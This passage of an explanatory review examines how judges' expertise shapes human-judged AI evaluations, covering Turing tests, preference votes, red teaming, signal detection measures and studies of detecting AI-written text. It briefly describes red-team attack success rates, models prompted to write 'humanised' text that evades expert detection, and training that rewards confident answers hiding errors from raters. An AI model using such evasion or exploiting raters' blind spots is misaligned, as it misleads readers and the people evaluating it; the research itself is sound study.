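# Judge expertise as a hidden variable in human-judged AI evaluations

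## What a human-judged evaluation is, and what judges can be expert in

A human-judged evaluation tests an artificial intelligence (AI) system by collecting people's verdicts on it. Each judge reads what the system has written, compares it with something else, or questions the system directly, and then gives an opinion. The evaluators combine many such opinions into a number. Such tests exist because many of the qualities people want from a large language model (LLM), the sort of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no answer key. For example, a person has to judge whether a letter of condolence sounds sincere, because there is no correct answer for software to check it against.

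A judge is anyone whose verdict becomes data in an evaluation, whether that person reads, rates, votes, interrogates or attacks. The people who judge in one evaluation form its judge pool. Evaluators usually report the result as a fact about the system, such as how often it passed for human or beat a rival, but the result also depends on the pool. Different judges might have produced a different result for the same system, partly because some people know more than others about what they are judging.

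### Detection, preference rating and red teaming

In a detection test, the judge decides whether a human or a machine produced something. The simplest version gives a reader a finished text and asks who wrote it. The conversational version is the Turing test. *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) describes a series of these tests at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. Each judge typed messages for five minutes to two hidden parties at once, knowing that one was a person and the other a program, and then marked each as human, machine or unsure. A program's score was the share of its judges who failed to identify it as a machine. A program named Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, reached the 30 per cent that Warwick and Shah take as the pass mark.

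A program's score depends on the scoring rules as well as the conversation. At the same event, a verdict of "unsure" counted in the program's favour. A program named Cleverbot sent no messages, apparently because of a technical fault, and earned a point because its judge marked it "unsure".

In preference rating, a judge picks the better of two answers. A visitor to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The basic measure is the win rate, the share of a model's comparisons in which people choose it. Evaluators can use many such votes to rank the models. Developers also collect preferences privately from paid raters and use them to train models.

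Red teaming is deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Suppose a developer asks fifty testers to get a new chatbot to explain how to make a poison, and gives each tester ten attempts. If 20 of the 500 attempts produce the explanation, the attack success rate is 4 per cent. Often a different person or a separate program decides whether a reply counts as a success.

Judges contribute different things to the three kinds of test. A judge who reads a finished text contributes only a verdict. An interrogator also chooses the questions, which produce much of the evidence for the verdict. In red teaming, the result depends almost entirely on the tester's requests. If the tester never thinks of the request that would expose a fault, the fault goes undiscovered and the system scores better as a result.

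### Four things "expert" can mean

Evaluators who write that they used expert judges may mean any of several abilities. LLM familiarity is experience with the output and behaviour of language models, such as a person gains from using chatbots every day. Domain expertise is training in the subject at hand. For example, a cardiologist who reads a chatbot's advice on chest pain will notice a wrong dose that most readers would miss. Probing skill is the ability to choose questions or inputs that reveal what a system is or does. Task practice is experience with the evaluation task itself, which means knowing the rating scale and the time limit, having a sense of how often the answer is "machine", and perhaps having learned from earlier mistakes.

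A judge can have one of these abilities and lack another. PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, imitated a patient with paranoia, and in a 1980 paper Colby and three colleagues tested whether psychiatrists could tell it from a human patient. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, an annotated edition of Turing's papers, reports five misidentifications in ten interviews, which is what tossing a coin would yield on average. The psychiatrists had ample domain expertise, but it equipped them to recognise paranoid talk, which PARRY produced, and not the signs of a computer program. Ten interviews are very few, but in four of the five errors the judge took a human being for the computer. Copeland attributes this to such judges' determination not to be fooled by a program. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates that kind of bias from an inability to tell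 humans and programs apart.

The Royal Society tests include an opposite case. One of the judges who took Eugene Goostman for a human was, by Warwick and Shah's account, an expert on machines and robotics who knew well how programs converse. The transcript shows this judge asking for the other party's height, weight, sex and age. A program can store answers to such questions in advance, or dodge them. When asked about weight, Eugene told a story about a grandfather who advised against volunteering information. The judge's questions made little use of their knowledge of machines. This is a single transcript, chosen by Warwick and Shah, who organise tests of this kind and defend the claim that Eugene passed. It shows that a judge can know about machines and still ask questions that make little use of that knowledge, but not how often this happens.

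A judge can be skilled at probing without knowing anything about AI. A barrister who has never used a chatbot knows how to return to an earlier question from a different angle to see whether the answers contradict each other. Practice at rating is also separate from other kinds of expertise. A paid rater who has compared ten thousand pairs of recipes written by language models, knows the rating guidelines by heart, and works quickly and consistently may still be unable to cook, and may never have asked a chatbot anything.

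A judge's confidence is not a reliable measure of any of this. Warwick and Shah recall an Oxford philosophy professor who took part with his students in nine Turing tests in 2008. The group then reported in a journal that telling the machines from the humans had been easy, but according to a later article in the same journal, they had been right in five of the nine.

In most judge pools, the four abilities are also somewhat correlated. People who use chatbots heavily are more likely than others to work with computers, to have tried to trick a chatbot for fun, and to have seen an evaluation before. Finding that heavy users judge differently therefore doesn't show which of their abilities caused the difference.

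### Expertise as a hidden variable

A hidden variable affects the result of a study, but the researchers neither record it nor hold it constant. Researchers who record each judge's experience can report separate scores for separate groups. Those who hold it constant, for example by recruiting only people who have never used a chatbot, get a score with a narrow but clear meaning. If they do neither, the score depends on both the system's behaviour and the mix of judges, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

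A small invented example gives the size of the problem. Let newcomers to chatbots take a certain program for a human in 60 per cent of conversations, and let regular users do so in 20 per cent. If newcomers make up a share *p* of the judge pool, the program's overall score, in per cent, is

60*p* + 20(1 − *p*).

A team whose pool is nine-tenths newcomers will report 56 per cent, while a team with equal numbers of newcomers and experienced judges will report 40 per cent. The program is the same in both studies, and so is the behaviour of each type of judge, but anyone comparing the two reports will see a fall of 16 points and look for the cause in the program.

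This happens only if expertise changes the verdicts and the pools differ in expertise. If the newcomers and the regulars had both scored 60, the mix of the two would not have mattered. Whether judge expertise causes a problem is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ for detection, preference and red teaming.

Leaving out the testers' expertise is a problem for safety claims because these often rest on a failure to find something. An attack success rate of 4 per cent is reassuring about attackers who are no more skilled than the testers. If the testers were beginners, it is little evidence of how well a determined specialist would do. Readers who do not know how skilled the testers were cannot tell which attackers the result covers.

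The order of models in a ranking can depend on who the judges are. Suppose specialists prefer model A because its answers are correct, and general readers prefer model B because its answers are pleasant to read. Whichever group casts more votes then determines which model ranks higher. Both groups may be judging sensibly by their own standards, but a single ranking cannot show that they disagree.

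The limits of raters' expertise have wider effects when their ratings are used as training data. When developers train a model towards answers that raters like, the training does not penalize errors the raters cannot see, and it rewards a confident tone that impresses them. A later study can correct a misleading score, but a habit that the model has learned from its raters reaches every user.

### Turing on who should judge

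Before anyone had run such a test on a computer, Turing wrote in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948) that whether something seems intelligent depends as much on the observer's "state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One person might consider a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out the rules it followed, would not. Turing proposed an experiment in which a chess player faces either a human opponent or a "paper machine", an operator working through a set of written rules, in a separate room and without knowing which. He had carried out a rougher version himself. He specified that both the player and the human opponent should be "rather poor" at chess, and said that the player might then find it quite hard to tell which he was facing. This requirement limits the judge's domain expertise, presumably because a strong player would have noticed more.

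Two years later, Turing (1950) described the better-known version in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In this imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place. Turing's criterion was whether the interrogator goes wrong as often with the machine as in the game between the man and the woman.

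Elsewhere in the paper, Turing wrote that he expected computers in about fifty years to play so well that an "average interrogator" would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Warwick and Shah read this as the pass mark, so that a machine passes if judges are wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. They concede that the sentence looks more like a prediction, but argue that Turing stated numerical conditions nowhere else. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, distinguish the prediction from the criterion and assign the figures only to the prediction. Turing's text supports them, because the sentence begins "I believe" and comes after he has stated the criterion.

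A fixed mark of 30 per cent has no human baseline, so it is easier to reach with gullible judges than with sharp ones. Comparing the machine's results with those of the game between a man and a woman partly corrects for this, because the same kind of judge sets the baseline. If a pool of interrogators goes wrong in 40 per cent of the games between a man and a woman, the machine has to fool them 40 per cent of the time. If a sharper pool goes wrong in only 10 per cent, the machine needs only 10 per cent. The correction is incomplete because a judge who knows a great deal about computers has an advantage over the machine but none over the man.

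Turing returned to the question in a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, recorded on 10 January 1952. He now wanted the machine to deceive a considerable proportion of a jury whose members, according to the script in *The Essential Turing*, "should not be expert about machines". He gave no reason for this condition, but a later remark in the discussion suggests one: people stop regarding a process as thinking once they can follow the cause and effect inside it. Each juror would judge many times and sometimes face a real man, so that nobody could simply answer "machine" every time.

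Newman, who could hardly have sat on this jury because he had worked with the Manchester computer, said that he would like to try some of the questions himself. He supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred, and Turing replied that it would be at least a hundred years. Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, cites this exchange against the common belief that Turing expected a machine to pass around the year 2000. The later date applies to a harder test, with no five-minute limit and no restriction on what the judge may ask.

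Philosophers have argued since then over whether it is fair to exclude experts. Copeland uses the name "fiendish expert" objections for arguments that a specialist could expose the computer by asking a particular question. In 1990, for example, Robert French proposed exploiting the fact that people recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one. An interrogator could time both players on such word pairs and identify the machine by its unusual pattern of response times. Copeland replies that the rules allow questions but not laboratory measurements, and that Turing's reasons for excluding experts on machines apply equally to experts on minds.

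This seems right as a reading of Turing, but anyone designing a test today still has to choose judges to suit its aim. Ordinary judges are the right choice for learning how a system strikes the public. Finding out whether any difference from a human can still be detected requires the best interrogator available, because ordinary judges will tend to miss some differences. Turing's condition was also easier to apply in 1952, when few people outside a handful of laboratories had used a computer. Familiarity with chatbots varies by degree, and what counts as an "average" judge changes as the public gains experience.

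### ELIZA and the ELIZA effect

The first famous case of people reading too much into a conversational program came in the 1960s. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that looked for keywords in a typed sentence and transformed the sentence using fixed rules. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could match "you" and "me", keep the words between them, and reply "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it replied with a remark without content or used something the user had typed earlier.

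ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, a shrewd choice because patients assume that a therapist's remarks have a purpose. If a therapist hears about a boat trip and says "Tell me about boats", the patient does not conclude that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that users themselves supplied the knowledge and insight they credited to the program. Some users were very hard to convince that no human was answering. The tendency to attribute understanding to a program based on such replies is now known as the ELIZA effect.

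Weizenbaum expected people to stop believing that a program understood them once its workings were explained. When an observer understands how a program works, he wrote, its "magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks that he could have written it himself. Turing made a similar remark in 1948 about the man who has found out the rules. But IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users still felt close to ELIZA after Weizenbaum had told them how it worked and that it understood nothing. His own secretary, who had watched him build it over many months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Her request does not show that she believed the program understood her, and nobody asked her to judge it. But she had seen more of ELIZA than almost anyone, and she still did not treat it as the curiosity that Weizenbaum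 thought it was.

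## How a judge's verdict is formed

A judge may take a machine's text for a person's because they noticed nothing odd, or because they had suspicions but gave the writer the benefit of the doubt. The verdict is the same either way. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well a judge can tell the two kinds of text apart and how much evidence the judge needs before calling a text machine-written. The theory dates from the 1950s and became a standard tool for studying tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise.

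### Sensitivity and criterion

In this theory, the judge reduces everything they notice about a text to one quantity, the strength of the evidence that a machine wrote it. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares this to looking down a foggy street, where the sound of footsteps, a trace of perfume and a vague outline add up to a single impression that someone is coming. The judge answers "AI" if the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion, and "human" otherwise.

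The evidence varies from text to text. Some people write stiffly and some AI texts sound spontaneous, so the two sources overlap. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence from AI texts and the average from human texts, in standard deviations (the usual unit of statistical spread). A judge with a d' of 0 cannot tell the sources apart. To estimate it, a researcher needs the judge's true positive rate *H*, which is the share of AI texts called AI, and false positive rate *F*, the share of human texts called AI:

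d' = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. In an example from Landy, adapted here to texts, a judge answers "AI" for 47 of 60 AI texts and 21 of 60 human texts. The rates are 0.78 and 0.35, their *z* values are 0.78 and −0.39, and d' is the difference between the *z* values, 1.17.

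*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives a matching formula for the criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. Here *c* measures how far the cut-off lies from the neutral point halfway between the two averages. A judge with a positive *c* needs a lot of evidence before answering "AI", and a judge with a negative *c* needs only a little. The three judges below all have a d' of 1 and differ only in their criterion.

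| Judge | *c* | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | AI texts that pass as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | +1 | 31% | 7% | 69% |
| Neutral | 0 | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| Suspicious | −1 | 93% | 69% | 7% |

The same program would pass as human 69 per cent of the time with the first judge and 7 per cent with the last, although both judges are equally good at telling machines from people. Readers can therefore infer little about the program or the judge's ability from a pass rate unless they also know the false positive rate.

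Expectations and the consequences of mistakes both affect where a judge sets the criterion. A teacher who dreads accusing an honest student will want strong evidence, while a moderator clearing spam may not. Suppose a judge with a d' of 1 learns that only one text in five is AI-written. To make as few errors as possible, this judge should be so cautious that they identify only 19 per cent of the AI texts. Landy notes that people usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Two teams that use the same texts and equally able judges can therefore get different pass rates if they tell the judges different things about the proportion of AI texts.

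Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, reports an extreme case with language models as the judges. Four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from students or from an AI. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, had written some of the messages, and it called at most 14 per cent of its own messages AI. But its confidence ratings separated AI messages from student messages much better than its answers suggest. Given one message of each kind, using the ratings to choose the AI message would be right 69 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt. The model had considerable sensitivity but a very strict criterion for answering "AI", so counting only its answers would miss the sensitivity.

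The measure d' is independent of the judge's criterion only if the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread for human and AI texts. If human texts vary more, for instance, d' will change somewhat with the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal spread particularly doubtful. Researchers can check it by asking judges for graded answers, such as "probably AI" or "certainly AI", instead of a yes or no.

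### Two texts side by side

Many evaluations show the judge two texts and ask which one the machine wrote. The judge then no longer has to decide how much evidence is enough and can simply pick the text with more of it. An error occurs when the human text happens to look more like a machine's than the AI text does. The difference in evidence between the two texts averages d', and because both texts contribute random variation, its spread is √2 standard deviations instead of 1. This gives the formula for a choice between two alternatives:

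proportion correct = Φ(d'/√2).

Φ is the reverse of *z* and turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. With pairs, a judge with a d' of 2 is correct Φ(1.41), or 92 per cent, of the time, and a judge with a d' of 1 is correct 76 per cent of the time. The AI's win rate is the remainder, which is 24 per cent for a d' of 1. With single texts and a neutral criterion, the same two judges are correct 84 and 69 per cent of the time. Because the same judge looks more accurate with pairs, researchers should convert results from both kinds of study to d' before comparing them.

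Even when judges compare two options, some bias remains. Landy reports that people often favour the first or the second regardless of content, which is why careful experimenters show each pair in both orders. Preference votes are also choices between two texts, but where voters may answer that both are bad, their votes again depend on how good a text must be for them to accept it.

### Encoding and readout

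A d' near 0 can mean either that the texts carry no information about their source or that the judge fails to use the information they carry. Encoding is the information that a text contains about its source, and readout is the part of it that a judge extracts. The terms come from neuroscience. *MINT*, a paper on software for analysing neural recordings, points out that neurons may encode a stimulus while the animal uses little or none of that information.

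Only a failure of encoding is a fact about the model, because if judges fail at readout, better judges could expose the same model.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets out the best result that any judge could achieve. Imagine a list of every possible text, with the probability that a person would write it and the probability that the AI would. The best guess for each text is the likelier source, so all the errors come from the less likely one. When both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

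½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between the two probabilities, ignoring their signs. It is 0 if both sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

Suppose answers come in only three kinds: with typing errors, plain, and with heavy punctuation. People produce them in the proportions 30, 60 and 10 per cent, and the AI in the proportions 10, 50 and 40. The differences are 20, 10 and 30 points, so TV is half their sum, or 0.3, and the lowest possible error rate is 35 per cent. A judge who scores 50 per cent on these texts has lost 15 points through poor readout and 35 that no amount of skill could recover.

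The limit depends on the human texts as well as the model's. Schnell stresses that there is no single distribution of human writing or of AI writing, since a model's output varies with its prompt and settings. A model might write business letters that nobody could distinguish from a clerk's, yet be easy to spot when it writes as a teenager. A claim that a model is "indistinguishable" therefore needs to specify whose writing it is being compared with and on what task.

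The limit is also different in a live conversation, because the interrogator's questions produce much of the evidence. In Schnell's terms, the choice of questions changes the two distributions, and the best questions make them differ the most. Skill at probing therefore adds to the available information, while skill at reading only makes better use of what is already there.

Proving that information is present is much easier than proving that it is absent. One reader or program that reliably separates the texts proves that the information exists, but even after a hundred readers fail, the next might succeed.

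Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, told some readers after each guess whether they were right. Those readers became significantly more accurate, and their confidence matched their performance more closely. Participants had started with false beliefs about how rigid and readable AI texts are. Feedback can't help anyone detect a difference that isn't there, so part of the readers' initial failure must have come from missing differences that were present in the texts.

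Laubrock found the same split inside language models. Simple classifiers that counted words and word pairs separated human from AI texts well, as did classifiers trained on the internal activity of six openly available models. The models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to one model's training data improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages. The experiment did not test whether human judges learn in a similar way. If they do, someone who has learned to spot AI in one kind of writing may do worse than a beginner on another.

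### Human readers against GPT-4 and GPT-5

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) measured encoding and readout on the same texts. The texts were answers to the Strange Stories test, in which people read short tales of deception, irony or misunderstanding and explain what a character is thinking or doing. They kept only fully correct answers, so that no judge could identify the source from a mistake in reasoning. This left 119 pairs of human and GPT-4 answers, and 120 pairs of human and GPT-5 answers.

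The judges were 3,824 people recruited online, and each saw one story with one pair of answers. Half had to pick out the AI's answer and half the person's. The researchers also gave the task to GPT-4 and GPT-5, and each model judged pairs that included answers from its own generation. They also trained a simple statistical classifier to identify the source from 12 features of the text, such as length, typing errors and punctuation density.

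| AI in the pair | Task | People: d' | People: approximate share correct | Same GPT generation: d' | Classifier: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Find the AI | 1.36 | 75% | 0.79 | 98.3% |
| GPT-4 | Find the human | 1.10 | 71% | −1.11 | 98.3% |
| GPT-5 | Find the AI | 0.77 | 65% | 2.09 | 92.5% |
| GPT-5 | Find the human | 0.27 | 55% | 2.01 | 92.5% |

Zhao and colleagues calculated d' as *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) directly from the choices between two answers, without dividing by √2, so their d' is already √2 times what the same judges would have on single texts. The right conversion to a percentage is therefore Φ(d'/2). For the highest human figure, 1.36, this gives 75 per cent, whereas Φ(d'/√2) would wrongly give 83.

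Even these percentages are a little low. The researchers calculated d' for each pair of answers from only eight judgements, and adjusted rates of 0 and 100 per cent because *z* is infinite at those values. With that adjustment, eight correct judgements out of eight give a d' of about 2.56, which converts to 90 per cent. GPT-5's scores of just over 2, or about 85 per cent, are therefore not far from the maximum.

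GPT-5's answers were harder to distinguish from people's than GPT-4's were, both for the classifier and for human judges. The classifier's accuracy fell by only 6 points between the two models, and it still got more than nine in ten pairs right. Human judges' accuracy fell by about 10 points when they were looking for the AI and by about 15 when they were looking for the human, which left them barely above chance in the second condition. A team that had run only that condition, with fewer people, could easily have reported that GPT-5's answers were indistinguishable from human ones, even though the texts contained distinguishing information, most of which the judges didn't use.

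The classifier had an advantage because it learned from labelled pairs about the same eight stories, while each person made one choice with no practice. Its score shows that the texts contain clues that tell them apart, but not that an ordinary reader could be expected to find them. GPT-5's result is a fairer comparison, since it also received no labelled examples. The fall in human accuracy may not be entirely due to the new AI model, because the second series also had new judges and newly collected human answers.

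The judges' use of clues explains part of the fall. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges rightly took the longer answer for the machine's. GPT-5's answers were not distinguishable from people's by length, and the best clues were denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Judges made little use of these and continued to rely on length. Zhao and colleagues scored how well the clues people used matched the clues that worked, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score dropped from 0.78 to 0.62 when judges were looking for the AI and from 0.70 to 0.35 when they were looking for the human. GPT-5, as a judge, scored 0.92 on both tasks.

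GPT-4's negative d' in the table also comes from length. When asked to find the human answer, it tended to choose the longer one, which was usually written by a model of its own generation. Length was an informative clue, but GPT-4 interpreted it backwards and so did worse than chance.

Judges also had to explain their choices in writing. Against GPT-4, the reasons they gave matched the clues they had used moderately well, scoring 0.64 and 0.62 on the same scale. GPT-5's explanations scored only 0.30. For example, they listed greater detail as a sign of AI, even though GPT-5 had treated detail as a sign of a human when choosing. The reasons human judges give are therefore a partial guide to what they respond to.

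Familiarity with LLMs made a difference to sensitivity in only one of the four conditions. Zhao and colleagues asked people how often they used chatbots and compared those who did so at least a few times a week with those who did so a few times a month or less. Frequent users had higher sensitivity only when looking for the AI's answer in pairs with GPT-5. There they relied on punctuation and typing errors rather than length, which led the researchers to suggest that exposure to chatbots helps people replace outdated clues.

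This explanation fits the GPT-4 results, since infrequent users could also see that one answer was longer. It fits the other GPT-5 condition less well. With only two answers, identifying the human one also identifies the AI's, so people who knew GPT-5's habits should have had the same advantage. Perhaps the instruction to look for a human turned their attention to other features, since all judges did worse under it, or perhaps the one positive result out of four was luck. How often people use a chatbot is only a rough measure of what they know about its writing, and one verdict per person is too little to measure individual skill.

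### Averages over mixed judge pools

The score of a mixed pool, as in the earlier example of newcomers and regular users, is a weighted average:

pool accuracy = sum of (group share × group accuracy).

Suppose novices are right 50 per cent of the time on a set of paired texts, the same as guessing, and experts are right 90 per cent of the time. A pool with 10 per cent experts and 90 per cent novices will score 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 90 = 54 per cent. A pool of half experts and half novices will score 70 per cent on the same texts.

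The first pool is likely to produce a "pass". Suppose it gives 150 verdicts, one per judge, and 81 are correct. If every judge guessed, the number correct would be at least that far from the expected 75 more than a third of the time, so by the usual statistical standard the result does not differ from chance. The second pool would get 105 of 150 right, which would happen by guessing less than once in 100,000 attempts. The team using the first pool would report that people cannot tell the AI from a human, while the team using the second would report that they clearly can.

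The first team would need about 1,200 verdicts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true accuracy of 54 per cent. Identifying the experts would take much less work. Fifteen of the 150 verdicts came from experts, and about 13 or 14 of those should be correct. The chance of getting 13 or more out of 15 by guessing is less than 1 in 250. These 15 verdicts alone are stronger evidence that the texts differ than all 150 together, because the other 135 add only noise. But the team must identify its experts beforehand, because if it picks out the best scorers afterwards, it will find some "experts" even among people who were all guessing.

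Pooling judges' data can also distort d'. If two judges both have a d' of 2, but one is suspicious (*c* = −1) and the other trusting (*c* = +1), the suspicious judge will label as AI 98 per cent of AI texts and 50 per cent of human texts, and the trusting judge 50 and 2 per cent. Their combined rates are 74 and 26 per cent, which give a d' of only 1.28. Stanislaw and Todorov advise combining people's data before calculating d' only if they have similar sensitivity and similar bias.

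*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 per cent of conversations, which was not significantly different from 50 per cent (plausible range 44 to 63). But the same interrogators judged real people to be human 67 per cent of the time, a significantly higher rate. If "AI" is treated as the answer to detect, the true positive rate was 46 per cent and the false positive rate 33 per cent, which gives a d' of about 0.34 and a criterion that leans towards "human". As a group, the interrogators could therefore tell GPT-4 from a person slightly better than chance, and some of them may have been much better at it than others.

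## Recognising AI-written text: what frequent use of chatbots teaches

Few people outside AI laboratories had read much prose by a language model before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so Clark, August and colleagues (2021) had no frequent users to recruit for *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. They asked untrained online workers to judge stories, news articles and recipes. Each worker rated five passages on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". The workers were right 58 per cent of the time with GPT-2 and 50 per cent, the same as guessing, with the newer GPT-3.

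Clark and colleagues then gave workers one of three kinds of brief training: advice about which clues to trust, labelled examples, or a labelled human passage beside a labelled machine one. Accuracy rose to only about 55 per cent, and only the examples produced a significant improvement. Later researchers often cite these results as evidence that people can't recognise AI text, but the workers had only a few minutes of practice in 2021. Many people have since spent hundreds of hours reading and editing what chatbots write.

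### Nine readers and 300 articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested whether such people are better at recognising AI-written text. Through the freelancing website Upwork, they hired readers to judge whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 English non-fiction articles. Half came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A language model wrote a counterpart to each of these, of similar length and from the same title and subtitle. Readers received the articles in five batches of 60, half human and half AI, in random order. They saw no titles, did not know that the articles formed pairs, and never learned whether their verdicts were right. For each article, they gave a verdict, a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and a paragraph of explanation.

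GPT-4o wrote the AI text in the first batch, and five people with varied experience of LLMs judged the batch. Four did little better than chance. The fifth, a freelance editor who worked on LLM-written text every day, was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds to the editor's, who also did well. They called the editor and the four recruits "experts" and the original four "non-experts".

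On this batch, the non-experts caught 56.7 per cent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52.5 per cent of the human ones, while the experts caught 92.7 per cent and wrongly flagged 3.3 per cent. (These false positive rates come from the paper's text. Its summary table gives 51.7 and 4.0 per cent, but the five experts' individual scores average 3.3.) The averages correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.1 for the non-experts and 3.3 for the experts. A team that had hired only non-experts would have concluded that GPT-4o's articles were indistinguishable from professional journalism.

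Despite this failure, the non-experts reported an average confidence of 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for the experts. Confidence ratings would therefore have been little help to a researcher deciding whose verdicts to trust.

### What the experts noticed

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53 per cent of their explanations and sentence structure in 36 per cent. Grammar and punctuation, originality, and the quality of quotations each came up in 22 to 25 per cent. The experts knew words that the models of the time overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and habits such as giving examples in threes. One expert noticed the names of people in the articles. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63 per cent of GPT-4o's articles and 70 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Another paid attention to quotations, which in AI articles tended to sound as though one person had said them all.

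Many of these signs are noticeable only when they recur across articles. A reporter quoting someone named Sarah, or an essay calling a bridge a testament to something, is not odd on its own. Models do these things unusually often, but only someone who has read a lot of a model's output can know that. This plausibly explains why frequent use would teach the skill, and why clever newcomers can't work it out from a single text.

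The non-experts looked at some of the same features as the experts but misread them. They treated any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words to look for. They expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but people make more mistakes. They also treated a neutral tone as a sign of AI, which is a serious error with news articles because reporters aim for a neutral tone.

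The experts' knowledge also caused errors. When they wrongly flagged human articles as AI-written, 31 per cent of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the journalist had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial". The reasons the experts gave may also differ from what influenced their judgements, as Zhao and colleagues found for judges of short answers.

### When the signs change

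Only the experts judged the other four batches. The second used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the third used GPT-4o, which then paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. The fourth used o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. For the fifth, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and instructed o1-pro to write articles that a reader using the guidebook would not recognise as AI-written. They called these articles "humanised".

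| AI writer | Experts' average: AI articles caught | Experts' average: human articles flagged | Annotator 3: AI articles caught | Majority vote: AI articles caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 87% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 93% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 17% | 97% |
| o1-pro, humanised | 74% | 7% | 0% | 100% |

Annotator 3 accounts for nearly all of the fall in the last two rows. This British copy editor, who used ChatGPT daily, had done well on the first three batches but then caught only 5 of the 30 articles by o1-pro (16.7 per cent) and none of the 30 humanised ones. The editor had begun to treat contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used them freely. On the final batch the editor called 59 of the 60 articles human. Without Annotator 3, the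 experts' average would have been 95 per cent for o1-pro and about 93 per cent for its humanised articles.

The failure was smaller with Claude. Annotator 2, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on lists of typical AI words, caught 80 per cent of its articles but also flagged 30 per cent of the human ones as AI-written. Three other experts who had never used Claude each caught at least 96.7 per cent of its articles. Familiarity with one model therefore often helped experts recognise another's writing, but it helped less when a reader depended on a single kind of clue.

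The experts were less confident about the harder batches. Their confidence averaged 4.21 for the o1-pro batch, lower than for the three earlier batches, and they gave 15 per cent of their verdicts on the humanised batch the lowest confidence rating.

The study's best-known result is that a majority vote of five experts classified 299 of the 300 articles correctly, missing one by o1-pro and flagging no human articles. Individually, the experts were right on between 79 and 96 per cent of the articles. Voting helps because readers who use different clues tend to make different mistakes. If five readers are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right 99 per cent of the time. The panel's score is therefore weak evidence of how well one frequent user can do alone.

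Ordinary readers in Japan had similar trouble with OpenAI's reasoning models. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, asked 403 members of the public to judge comments on government policy written by people and by seven language models. The participants had limited success. They were more likely to mistake o1's comments for human writing than GPT-4o's, and they were more confident when judging o1's. But in a statistical comparison of function words and grammatical patterns, o1's comments were on the whole no closer to human writing than GPT-4o's. An automatic classifier separated human from AI comments with 99.8 per cent accuracy. The newer model seems to have become more convincing to readers while remaining statistically distinguishable from human writers.

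Signs of AI writing can also reverse. The experts in Russell and colleagues' study associated AI articles with an absence of dashes and ellipses, but in Zhao and colleagues' later experiment, denser punctuation was among the best signs of GPT-5. The two studies used different kinds of text, so the change of model may not be the only reason for the reversal. But a reader who still applied the experts' rule in the later experiment would have done worse than one with no rule.

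### How far nine people can take the argument

Russell and colleagues conclude that people who often use LLMs for writing are accurate detectors, but their account of the recruitment supports a weaker claim. To find the four additional experts, they first hired ten frequent LLM users who had edited LLM-written text and worked in writing or editing. The ten first judged five articles, chosen because at most two of the original five readers had judged them correctly. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the rest of the first batch, where four reached the 54 out of 60 required to become experts.

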